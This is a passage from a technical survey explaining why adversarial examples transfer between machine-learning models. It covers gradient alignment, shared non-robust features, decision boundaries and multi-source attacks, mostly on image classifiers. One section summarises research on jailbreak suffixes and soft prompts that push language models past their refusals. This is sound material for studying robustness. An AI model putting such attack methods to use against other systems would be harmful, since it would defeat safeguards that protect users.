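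Much smaller perturbations, of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, always fooled the source but left the targets correct on 84% to 100% of the images. The derivation predicts this for weakly aligned models, since a white-box attack can be tiny while a transferred one must be many times larger. It is therefore misleading to call these networks "orthogonal". Their cosines are 4 to 16 times the typical random value, and averaging over 100 images should have mostly cancelled out random agreements and disagreements.

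### Tests on digits, malware and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. They trained a high-complexity version of each, which could fit its training data closely, and a simpler, low-complexity version. In most cases they kept the second version simpler with stronger regularization, a penalty on complicated solutions.

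The first task was to tell handwritten eights from nines. The source and target models learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. For every type of classifier they could attack through its gradients, the low-complexity version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Gradient size tracked vulnerability only within a type, since one of the logistic classifiers had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable.

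Demontis and colleagues found that gradient alignment between pairs of models correlated significantly with transfer, as the derivation implies. They measured alignment on unaltered test images, and transfer as the target's error rate under transferred attack divided by its error rate under white-box attack. Pairs with better-aligned gradients also produced more similar perturbations, but this is weaker evidence, because attacks that follow similar gradients will resemble each other.

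Simpler source models produced attacks that transferred better on average, and their loss surfaces varied less from one training sample to another. These attacks transferred about as well when the source was trained on only a fifth of the data. The second task, detecting Android malware, confirmed the main results. The classifiers used 5,000 yes-or-no features of each app, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features but remove none, so that the malware would still work.

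The results for the random forests indicate that transfer can happen without aligned gradients. A forest classifies an input by checking whether individual features exceed thresholds, so a very small change usually has no effect on its output and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The derivation would therefore predict no transfer to it, but small perturbations built on most of the other models fooled the forests that classified digits. In one tree, the decision depended on whether a particular pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on malware, because an attack that changes only a few features is unlikely to affect every tree.

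The researchers used photographs of faces only to study poisoning, in which the attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. Simple source models had no general advantage in poisoning. For poisoned digits, the best sources were mostly those that matched the target's complexity, and for faces, the transfer rates of simple and complex sources did not differ significantly. The advice to attack through a simple model therefore applies to adversarial examples, though with exceptions.

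### Alignment and smoothness in larger networks

The neural networks in the digit experiment had two hidden layers of 50 units each, which is tiny by current standards. Later researchers have measured gradient alignment in larger networks. Alignment and transfer usually rise together there, but the effect of alignment is hard to separate from other influences.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found a conflict between alignment and smoothness in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. They define a model as smoother when its gradient changes more slowly as the input changes. They varied the strength of adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Stronger training made source models smoother but less aligned with ordinary targets. Transfer improved at first, while the gain in smoothness was large, then declined as alignment kept falling. This partly contradicts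 the earlier finding that more strongly regularized sources transfer better.

Their comparison of training methods for a ResNet-18 network shows the same conflict. With pixel changes of up to 4 levels out of 255, attacks built on an ordinarily trained source fooled a DenseNet-121 network 70.7% of the time. Penalizing the source's input gradients during training made it smoother but reduced the rate to 63.7%. Another method, sharpness-aware minimization, produced less smoothness but better alignment and raised the rate to 88.5%. When the limit was 8 levels, the gradient penalty also raised the rate, from 93.0% to 96.9%. Smoothness probably matters more for larger perturbations because the straight-line approximation has to hold over a longer distance.

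In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) deliberately increased alignment by training a ResNet-50 further to imitate the outputs of a separately trained ResNet-18. This raised the average cosine between the two models' gradients from 0.043 to 0.096. Attacks built on the ResNet-50 then fooled a ResNet-18 about 80% of the time, up from 45%. The training also cut the length of the ResNet-50's gradient from 0.056 to 0.032, a sign of a smoother loss surface, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. However, success against a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, rose by only 1.6 points, whereas smoothing alone would probably have helped more evenly across targets.

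The same pattern appears in models that match pictures to text. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built perturbations on a version of the model CLIP, starting either from real photographs or from inputs with little content, such as random noise. The perturbations from photographs aligned better than those from noise with the gradients of two dissimilar models, ALBEF and TCL, and transferred better to them. The perturbations from noise aligned better with the gradients of a second version of CLIP than with those of ALBEF and TCL, and also transferred better to it. Part of a source model's gradient thus seems to be common to many models, and part only to closely related ones.

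Average gradient alignment does not always predict which of two groups of networks will show more transfer. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) attacked small networks that estimate the direction of motion in a film, some modeled on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system and others conventional. The fly networks' gradients had an average cosine of 0.14 with one another, higher than the average among conventional networks of the same size, so one would expect more transfer between the fly networks. But when each perturbation was just large enough to fool its source, 29% transferred between the conventional networks and only 15% between the fly networks. When the perturbations had the same size limit for every source, the order reversed, with 50% transferring between the conventional networks and 61% between the fly networks.

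### Attacks that take many steps

The derivation assumes a single small step, but strong attacks take dozens and recompute the source's gradient after each one. Liu and colleagues observed that the gradient changes direction dramatically as the perturbation grows, so alignment at the original image may be a poor predictor of alignment where the attack ends up.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, tracked the cosine between source and target gradients during attacks on ten pairs of image networks of the same design. After some initial steps, the gradients became less and less alike. One reason is that the attack fools the source before it fools the target. Suppose the source already labels an altered image of a panda "wombat", while the target still labels it "panda", with "koala" second most likely. The source's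 gradient now pushes mainly towards "wombat", but the quickest way to fool the target may be towards "koala". Each step makes the source's predictions differ more from the target's, which can make the gradients less aligned at the next step.

The networks also differ in which of their internal units are active for a given input, which also affects the gradient. Li and colleagues tested both causes by substituting the target's predictions, or its pattern of active units, into the source's gradient calculation. Either substitution markedly improved transfer. The predictions seemed to matter more in the early steps, and the active units slightly more at the end.

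Recent theory has kept the gradient account but added conditions. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which studies attacks on closed models that accept images and text, proves that its method has an advantage after one gradient step if the target's gradient changes only gradually. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) divides the source's gradient into a part that transfers and a part specific to the source, which it places mainly in the image's fine detail. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) considers groups of source and target models rather than a single pair. It splits an attack's expected failure on unknown targets into its failure on the sources and a gap between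 the two groups, which can be large if the targets differ from the sources.

### Why the derivation doesn't carry over to text

An attacker can't change words by tiny amounts, and so can't shrink ε until the loss is nearly linear. Programs that search for jailbreaks still use gradients, but rely on them less. In the method of Zou and colleagues, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes it, the program uses the gradient to find promising replacements, then computes the actual loss for a sample of them to choose one. Unlike in the derivation, the direction of the gradient therefore doesn't determine the finished attack.

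The cosine between two language models' gradients may also be undefined. Unlike image classifiers that receive the same pixels, the models may divide text into different tokens, and their token gradients then have no matching entries.

Inside a language model, each token becomes a list of numbers that can change by small amounts, but each model has its own coordinates for these lists. Gupta and colleagues show why this matters with two networks that compute the same function, but the second network's internal coordinates are a random rotation of the first's. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. But when a change to the first network's internal numbers is copied into the second, it keeps only a fraction of its effect, equal to the cosine between two random directions. With 4,096 internal dimensions, this fraction is typically about 0.016 in magnitude and is as likely to be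 negative as positive.

They also tested this on real language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into a model in place of words. Soft prompts optimized to make one model comply with harmful requests mostly did not work on other models, even those that used lists of the same length. These prompts did transfer between models whose internal coordinates were closely aligned. Soft prompts could fail to transfer even between two models with identical behaviour, so such a failure is weak evidence that two models have different vulnerabilities.

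In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied suffixes, which are short strings of nonsense that an attacker adds to a request. They compared transfer with measurements based on the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing. Transfer was strongly correlated with how much the request activated this direction without the suffix, how far the suffix pushed the activity away from it, and how much the suffix shifted the activity in other directions. These measurements describe the effect of a request or suffix inside a model and, unlike gradient alignment, don't directly compare two models, so a suffix that scores well on them may simply be a strong attack.

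## Theory: shared features and nearby decision boundaries

Researchers have looked to the data to explain why separately trained models have aligned gradients. Models that learn to distinguish the same classes may have decision boundaries in nearly the same places, or may rely on the same pixel patterns.

### Shared directions of attack

An attack can succeed without following the gradient exactly. If a fifth of the rise in loss that the gradient direction produces is enough to change the label, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.2 will succeed. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that up to 1/0.2² = 25 such directions can be at right angles to one another, which gives up to 25 independent ways to attack the image.

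In a test of two fully connected networks of different depths, trained on MNIST, an average of 44.28 independent directions of perturbation per image fooled the source network, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%, so the attacks fill a continuous region of the image space. Two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, shared far fewer directions, with 15.18 working on the source and only 2.24 on the target.

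These counts depend on how large the attack is allowed to be. If the loss is linear, doubling the permitted length halves the cosine an attack needs, and so quadruples the number of directions. Tramèr and colleagues allowed a length of 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 18% of the full brightness range. If the changes had to be invisible, there would be far fewer directions for the networks to share.

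### The gap between two boundaries

A decision boundary is the border in the space of images where a classifier's label changes. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart these boundaries are for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. Starting from each test image, they moved in a straight line towards the nearest image of another class, an adversarial example, or a random point with a different label. Along each line, they recorded the distance to the source model's boundary and the gap between that boundary and the target model's.

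For most pairs of models and directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the boundary. In the direction of the nearest image of another class, for example, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units away, and the other two models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. An attack that goes slightly past the source model's boundary will therefore often cross the target's too. Attackers choose directions in which the boundary is near the input, but the models' boundaries were close to each other even in random directions, so the models divide up the space in similar ways.

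Adversarial training moved the boundary too little to stop transfer. The source network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average in the adversarial direction. The gap between it and the target's boundary was 0.32 units for an ordinary target and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. Attacking the trained target therefore took a perturbation of about 2.27 units, well below the permitted 5.

Some attacks need no source model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the handwritten 3s and all the 7s, then shifted each image a distance of 4 in the direction from its class's average to the other's. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They also proved that any accurate linear or quadratic classifier for this task must be vulnerable to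 the shift. The same shift works on all these models because of where the two classes lie in the data, whatever else the models have in common.

Changing the data can stop attacks from transferring between the same two types of model. In another experiment, two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear classifier can't use this pattern because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two and separate the digits perfectly. On ordinary digits, attacks had transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. On the altered digits, both classifiers were still easy to attack, but the attacks no longer transferred. Fooling both required combining the perturbations that fooled each one.

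### A theorem about accurate classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that under certain assumptions about the data, any two accurate classifiers must have adversarial perturbations in common. They describe the data with a generator, a function g that turns a list z of d random numbers into an image. The numbers might control things like the lighting or the shape of an object. The assumptions, slightly simplified, are:

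- Every image comes from the generator, and the numbers in z follow a standard normal distribution.
- The generator is smooth, meaning that if z moves by a distance t, the image changes by at most L · t, for some constant L.
- No class is dominant. If the classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, then no class's share plus δ exceeds one half.

Then for at least the following share of images, one perturbation of length η or less changes the label that each classifier gives:

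1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)) − 2δ

Without the last term, this is their bound for a single classifier. If η = 2L, at least 83% of images have a perturbation that fools a given classifier. If two classifiers are each wrong on 2.5% of images, they can disagree on at most 5%. The last term then lowers the bound by 10 points, so at least 73% of images have a perturbation that fools both.

The proof works class by class. For "cat", it considers all the images that at least one of the classifiers labels "cat". By the third assumption, the images that neither labels "cat" make up at least half of the distribution. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a known property of the normal distribution, implies that a region holding half of the probability comes within a short distance of nearly every point. A small change in z is therefore enough to turn nearly every "cat" image into one that neither classifier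 labels "cat", and because the generator is smooth, the image changes only by a limited amount. The proof then removes the images on which the classifiers already disagreed. Each of these counts under two classes, once for each classifier's label, so removing them subtracts 2δ from the bound.

These perturbations are smaller relative to the image when d is larger. The typical length of z is about √d, so a perturbation of length 2 is 20% of an image's length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000, if L = 1 and images are about as long as their lists z.

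The proof doesn't depend on how either classifier works or what data it was trained on, so two developers can't avoid the result by choosing different architectures or training methods. They could avoid it only if their classifiers disagreed more often, which is impossible when both are accurate, so in this sense accurate models must share some weakness.

However, the theorem also applies to a classifier that is always right. The perturbed image in the proof is itself an output of the generator, so it may really belong to another class, in which case the new label is correct. Fawzi and colleagues apply the theorem to human vision and conclude that either small changes can fool people too, or smooth generators with large d describe natural images poorly. The theorem also shows only that a common perturbation exists, so an attacker who works on one model may find a different perturbation that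 doesn't transfer.

The theorem's bound is also much larger than the perturbations real attacks need. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the single-classifier bound implies that perturbations of at most 10% of an image's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of images. The researchers found that perturbations of 0.023%, about 400 times smaller, were enough for a network called VGG. Something other than the theorem must explain why such small perturbations exist and why some of them transfer.

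### Patterns that predict the label but people don't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and so helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image in the worst permitted way. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier will use a faint texture as readily as a tail or an ear.

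To test this, they changed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting data set is full of mistakes, such as clear pictures of dogs labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When they picked the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

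A second version assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so every altered cat, for instance, became a "deer". A network that relied on what people can see would learn to call cats deer and do worse than guessing on the test photographs. Accuracy was 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

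If separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that manipulates those features will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on adversarial images built against a ResNet-50 and relabelled by a fixed rule. Attacks from the ResNet-50 transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from these images. This fits the explanation, but with only one source network, the experiment can't distinguish features shared with the ResNet-50 from a general fragility of some architectures.

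### Bugs that do not transfer

A reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. Nakkiran calls these bugs, meaning flaws in one trained network that don't reflect any pattern in the data. To find them, he searched for perturbations that made one ResNet-18 give the wrong label while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the right one.

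The search succeeded on 98.6% of images, compared with 99.6% for the standard attack. But when Nakkiran tested the resulting images on a newly trained ResNet-18, only 0.8% produced the intended wrong label, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule for shifting the labels. A network trained on images from the standard attack classified 23.7% of clean photographs correctly, while one trained on images from the search classified only 2.5% correctly. The second network had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, which it gave to 75.9% of the clean photographs.

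Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no weak directions. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorized the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test image when the pixels changed by 0.01.

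Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, and a footnote in their original paper does allow for other causes. Their main claim, that useful non-robust features exist and ordinary attacks exploit them, still holds, so fixing every bug would not make models safe from attack. The exchange even strengthens the link with transfer, because a new network trained on the attacks that didn't transfer also learned nothing useful from them. Many readers took the title to mean that adversarial examples are never bugs, and that stronger claim is wrong.

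Nakkiran's result also makes low transfer rates harder to interpret. Between networks with the same architecture and training data, 52.1% or 0.8% of attacks transferred, depending on how he searched for them. A low rate may mean only that the search found bugs specific to one model, even if the two models share many weaknesses.

To measure how common bugs are among ordinary attacks, Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and tried each successful attack on four retrained copies. They counted an attack as a bug if it moved the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between photographs of the two classes. Bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by up to 3 brightness levels out of 255, 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8. So larger perturbations may transfer better partly because they are more likely to involve features.

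This definition of a bug already assumes that bugs don't transfer, so a different test is useful. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images, as they had done with the training images. About 95% of standard attacks kept their wrong label, but about 86% of the attacks designed not to transfer went back to the right label, even on the network they were built against. Bugs therefore seem to be a different and more fragile kind of failure.

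### What the shared features might be

Researchers disagree about the nature of non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a model should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

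In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain transfer by how networks arrange features internally. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions that stand for different features can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these side effects. Networks trained on similar data tend to arrange their features in similar ways, so they have similar side effects. In small artificial networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. Superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in these networks, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim it is the only cause.

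Features can also be common to only some models. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that networks trained to resist very small perturbations have features that overlap with those of every ordinary network tested, although no ordinary network's features overlap much with those of all the others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to changes in similar parts of an image, even when their architectures differ. Attacks transferred better among these classifiers than between them and ordinary ones. Adversarial training may therefore leave each model with fewer weaknesses but make the remaining ones more widely shared.

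### The same mistake or a different one

Suppose an attack changes a picture of a cat so that one model labels it "dog". A second model might still label it "cat", or it might label it "dog" or "frog". Both wrong labels count as transfer, but *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) counts them separately, with "dog" as a same mistake and "frog" as a different mistake.

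Two models can both be wrong because the attack has damaged the evidence for "cat", leaving each to choose some other answer. If they chose at random among nine wrong classes, they would agree 11% of the time. If the attack has added a pattern that both models treat as evidence for "dog", they should agree more often, say 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, agreement on a wrong answer is about seven times as likely if the models share a feature as if the image is only damaged. Knowing only that both models were wrong doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

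The 11% baseline is too low if models naturally tend to confuse certain classes, as many do with cats and dogs. A better test is a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong class at random. Waseda and colleagues ran such attacks on photographs of 100 aircraft models, where random mistakes would match about 1% of the time. When attacks built on a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16, the two networks gave the same wrong answer in 6.0% to 9.8% of cases, depending on the method. This is clear evidence that the networks share something, though most of their mistakes differed. Attacks aimed at any wrong class produced many more matching mistakes, but natural confusion could account for some of them. Even when the two networks' wrong answers differed under these attacks, both tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer.

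On simpler data sets with ten classes, most transferred attacks caused the same mistake in both models, and the rate of same mistakes was closely tied to the overall transfer rate, with correlations above 0.99. But even when two networks had the same architecture and initial weights, about 20% of one-step targeted attacks on one set of photographs caused different mistakes. Larger perturbations produced more same mistakes without reducing the different ones.

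Waseda and colleagues suggest that one image can contain features of two wrong classes, which different models weigh differently. To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 images to push a ResNet-18 towards one random class and a VGG-16 towards another. They then repeated the relabelling experiment, training new networks on these images with each set of classes as labels. With the ResNet-18's classes, new networks of the two types scored 51.3% and 53.9% on clean photographs. With the VGG-16's classes, a new VGG-16 scored 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 scored 10.2%, no better than guessing. The images therefore contained patterns of both classes, but the new ResNet-18 could not learn those of the VGG-16's classes.

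Two models can rely on the same features and still show little transfer. In one mathematical example, two classifiers use the same 1,000 weak features, but one puts most weight on the early features and the other on the late ones. Both are over 99% accurate. If an attacker reverses the first half of the features, the first classifier's accuracy falls below 10%, while the second's stays above 90%.

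If shared features cause models to make the same mistakes, attacks built on several models should cause the same mistake more often, because they have to use patterns that all of the source models respond to. Waseda and colleagues found this when they added a DenseNet-121 to the ResNet-18 as a second source. Among the targeted attacks that fooled both the ResNet-18 and the VGG-16, the share that caused the same mistake in both rose from 63% to 80%.

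### What each account predicts

The accounts are compatible, and which one matters most may depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares two attack methods on programs that detect faked images. Transfer depended more on a shared underlying architecture with one method, and more on shared pretraining and training data with the other. This could mean that the first exploits nearby boundaries and the second shared features, though the study did not measure gradients or internal representations. Each account does make some predictions of its own:

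- If nearby boundaries cause transfer, an attack should start to transfer once it goes past the source's boundary by more than the gap between the models. The boundaries should also be close in directions that no attacker would choose.
- The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues implies that accurate classifiers have common perturbations even when attacks built on either one fail on the other. The altered 3s and 7s show that this combination is possible, since a combined perturbation fooled both classifiers.
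- If shared features cause transfer, a new model should be able to learn the real classes from relabelled attacks, and two fooled models should agree on a randomly chosen wrong class more often than chance.
- If an attack exploits a bug, it should fail on a copy of the same network retrained on the same data.
- If interference between features causes transfer, the rate should rise as two models' internal arrangements of features become more alike, even if the models are equally accurate throughout.

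## Experiments on image classifiers

Much of the evidence for these accounts comes from small networks and simple images. Experiments on networks trained on ImageNet give a better idea of how often attacks transfer between models that people use. One group has also used the transfer rate to measure how similar two networks are.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. In 2016, Liu and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of attack transfer among three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five networks labelled the 100 test photographs correctly before the attack, so the changed pixels caused the errors that followed.

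Untargeted attacks usually transferred, but the rate depended on the direction. Attacks built on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, while attacks built on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 61% of the time. Transfer was not visibly better between models of the same family. ResNet-50 misclassified 83% of the attacks built on VGG-16, compared with 82% and 79% of those built on the other two ResNets. The test used 100 images, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

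For the targeted attacks, the researchers assigned each photograph a wrong label far in meaning from the correct one. The attacks always produced that label on the source network, but at most 4% of the time on any other network. The success rate averaged about 1.6% across all 20 pairs of source and target networks, well above the 0.1% expected from picking among ImageNet's 1,000 labels at random. Pairs of ResNets averaged 2.5% and the other pairs 1.1%, which hints that targeted attacks can reveal similarities between related networks that untargeted ones miss.

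Targeted attacks are harder because they have to move the image into the region of one particular label, while an untargeted attack only has to move it out of the correct label's region. Liu and colleagues mapped these regions on a flat slice through the space of images, centred on a photograph of an anemone fish. Each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the slice, so an attacker restricted to it could not have reached most target labels. The borders of the correct region nearly coincided across the five networks, but VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region that the others lacked, so an attack that ends there fools only VGG-16.

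### What stronger attacks have changed

The perturbations in that study were large enough for a person to notice. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attack methods and compared them with a limit of 16 levels out of 255 per pixel. They built most of the attacks on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 photographs. Their targets included vision transformers such as ViT and Swin, which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. These are the error rates under four untargeted attacks built on the ResNet-50:

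| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 19.4% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Ten plain steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

The plain ten-step attack almost always fools its source but rarely fools ViT, because it overfits to the source's loss surface. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, nearly doubles the success rate on ViT. The strongest method, OPS, computes gradients on randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image and raises the rate to 90.6%. All the attacks use the same ResNet-50 and ViT, so this twelvefold difference comes entirely from the attack, as the gap in Nakkiran's experiment did.

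Targeted attacks have also improved. A method that raises the score of the chosen label produced that label 22.8% of the time on VGG-16 and 2.4% on ViT. Another method, which selects new transformations of the image at every step, succeeded 80.5% of the time on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. Targeted transfer almost always failed in 2016 largely because the attacks were weak, and the networks had more in common than those failures suggested.

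Transfer from convolutional networks to transformers is still harder for most methods. *NAT* (2025) reports tests of an attack based on VGG-16 against 41 ImageNet networks. With one attempt per image, the attack fooled 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average and seven transformers 25.0% of the time. With 40 attempts, the rate on the transformers rose to 53.5%.

Wang and colleagues also warn about two details that can change a measured rate. Recent releases of the standard pretrained ResNets are more robust than older ones with the same names, so "ResNet-50" doesn't fully identify a target. Several studies test images with unrounded pixel values, although an attacker would usually have to save the image as an ordinary file, which rounds them.

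### Attacks on several sources at once

An attacker with several source models can search for one perturbation that fools them all. In 2016, Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that four of their five networks gave to each label, attacked that average, and tested the result on the fifth network. Untargeted attacks made this way fooled the fifth network 94% to 100% of the time, with smaller perturbations than attacks built on a single network.

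The gain was larger for targeted attacks. Images built on four networks produced the chosen label on the fifth 38% to 46% of the time when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. Each ResNet had two other ResNets among its sources, which probably explains much of its higher rate. The researchers also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a company whose image-labelling service used a model, training data and labels they did not know. They judged the service's labels to be close to the chosen one for 18% of the images built on four networks and 2% of those built on VGG-16 alone.

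Adding source models helps less when they are all of one type. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic untargeted attack on four convolutional networks fooled the four transformers 32% to 68% of the time, compared with 15% to 28% for the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone. But the targeted version of the basic attack made the transformers output the chosen label less than 1% of the time.

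Another team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 sources, including both convolutional networks and transformers. They limited the change to 8 levels per pixel and aimed for five chosen labels on target networks with different architectures from the sources. The success rate roughly followed

success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of sources. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, though this has to stop before the rate reaches 100%. The slope α depended on the target's architecture. With their best method, the rates for two of the labels ranged from 58% to 79% across three target networks.

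The same team offers a statistical explanation for the improvement. If the sources are independent random draws from the population of all models, the gap between the attack's average loss on that population and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Real sources don't meet this condition, since most were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and the team treats the theorem only as motivation.

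Averaging the gradients of many networks doesn't work well, because nearly perpendicular gradients partly cancel. The average of 64 perpendicular gradients of equal length is only an eighth as long as each one. In the experiments, the averaged gradient shrank almost to zero as the team added source networks, and the search stalled. The team therefore used a method that favours directions on which the networks' gradients agree.

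An attack that fools 64 varied networks and then a 65th is good evidence that many networks share a weakness. It is much less useful for judging what any particular pair shares, because adding source networks makes the attack stronger against nearly every target.

### A similarity index built from transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, proposed using transfer to measure how alike two networks are. They call their index Similarity by Attack Transferability, or SAT. To compare networks A and B, they take the set X of images that both label correctly. For each image x with correct label y, they build one attack on A, called x_A, and one on B, called x_B, and try each on the other network:

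SAT(A, B) = log max{εₛ, 100 · (1 / 2|X|) · Σ [1(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 1(B(x_A) ≠ y)]}

Here |X| is the number of images, and each 1(…) equals one if the network errs and zero otherwise. The small constant εₛ only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose X contains 4,000 images, attacks built on A fool B on 1,200 of them, and attacks built on B fool A on 400. The success rates are 30% and 10%, which average 20%, so SAT is the natural logarithm of 20, or 3.00. If every attack succeeds, the score is log 100, or 4.61.

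Restricting X to images that both networks label correctly excludes the errors they would make without an attack. Averaging the two directions of transfer makes the index symmetric but hides any difference between them. SAT also does not correct for fragility, so a network that is easy to fool will look similar to every other network.

Hwang and colleagues applied the index to 69 ImageNet networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%. They chose this narrow range so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison, and they left out networks trained on extra data or by distillation. The attack took 50 steps and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. They used 5,000 images, a tenth of ImageNet's validation set. When they repeated the measurement for one pair of networks on ten random samples of that size, the underlying percentage had a standard deviation of only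 0.77 points.

To see how much of the variation comes from architecture, they also compared networks with the same architecture but different training. They did this for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. These are the average scores, with the corresponding percentages in brackets:

| What differs within the pair | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
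| Optimizer settings, such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average logarithm over all pairs of the 69 architectures was 2.73, which corresponds to a rate of about 15%. Percentages calculated this way are geometric means, so they understate the ordinary average when pairs differ a lot. For example, two pairs with rates of 5% and 45% have a geometric mean of 15% but an ordinary average of 25%.

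Between two ResNet-50s that differ only in their random seed, 69% of the attacks transfer. For this attack, 69% is therefore a more realistic ceiling than 100% for separately trained networks. The average transfer rate between two architectures is a little over a fifth of that ceiling.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture affects similarity more than training does. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, as they partly acknowledge, because the 69 networks also differ in their seeds, optimizer settings and parts of their training regimes. Some of the drop from 26% to 15% could therefore come from training. Training many architectures with the same recipe would separate the effects better.

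### Which design choices matter

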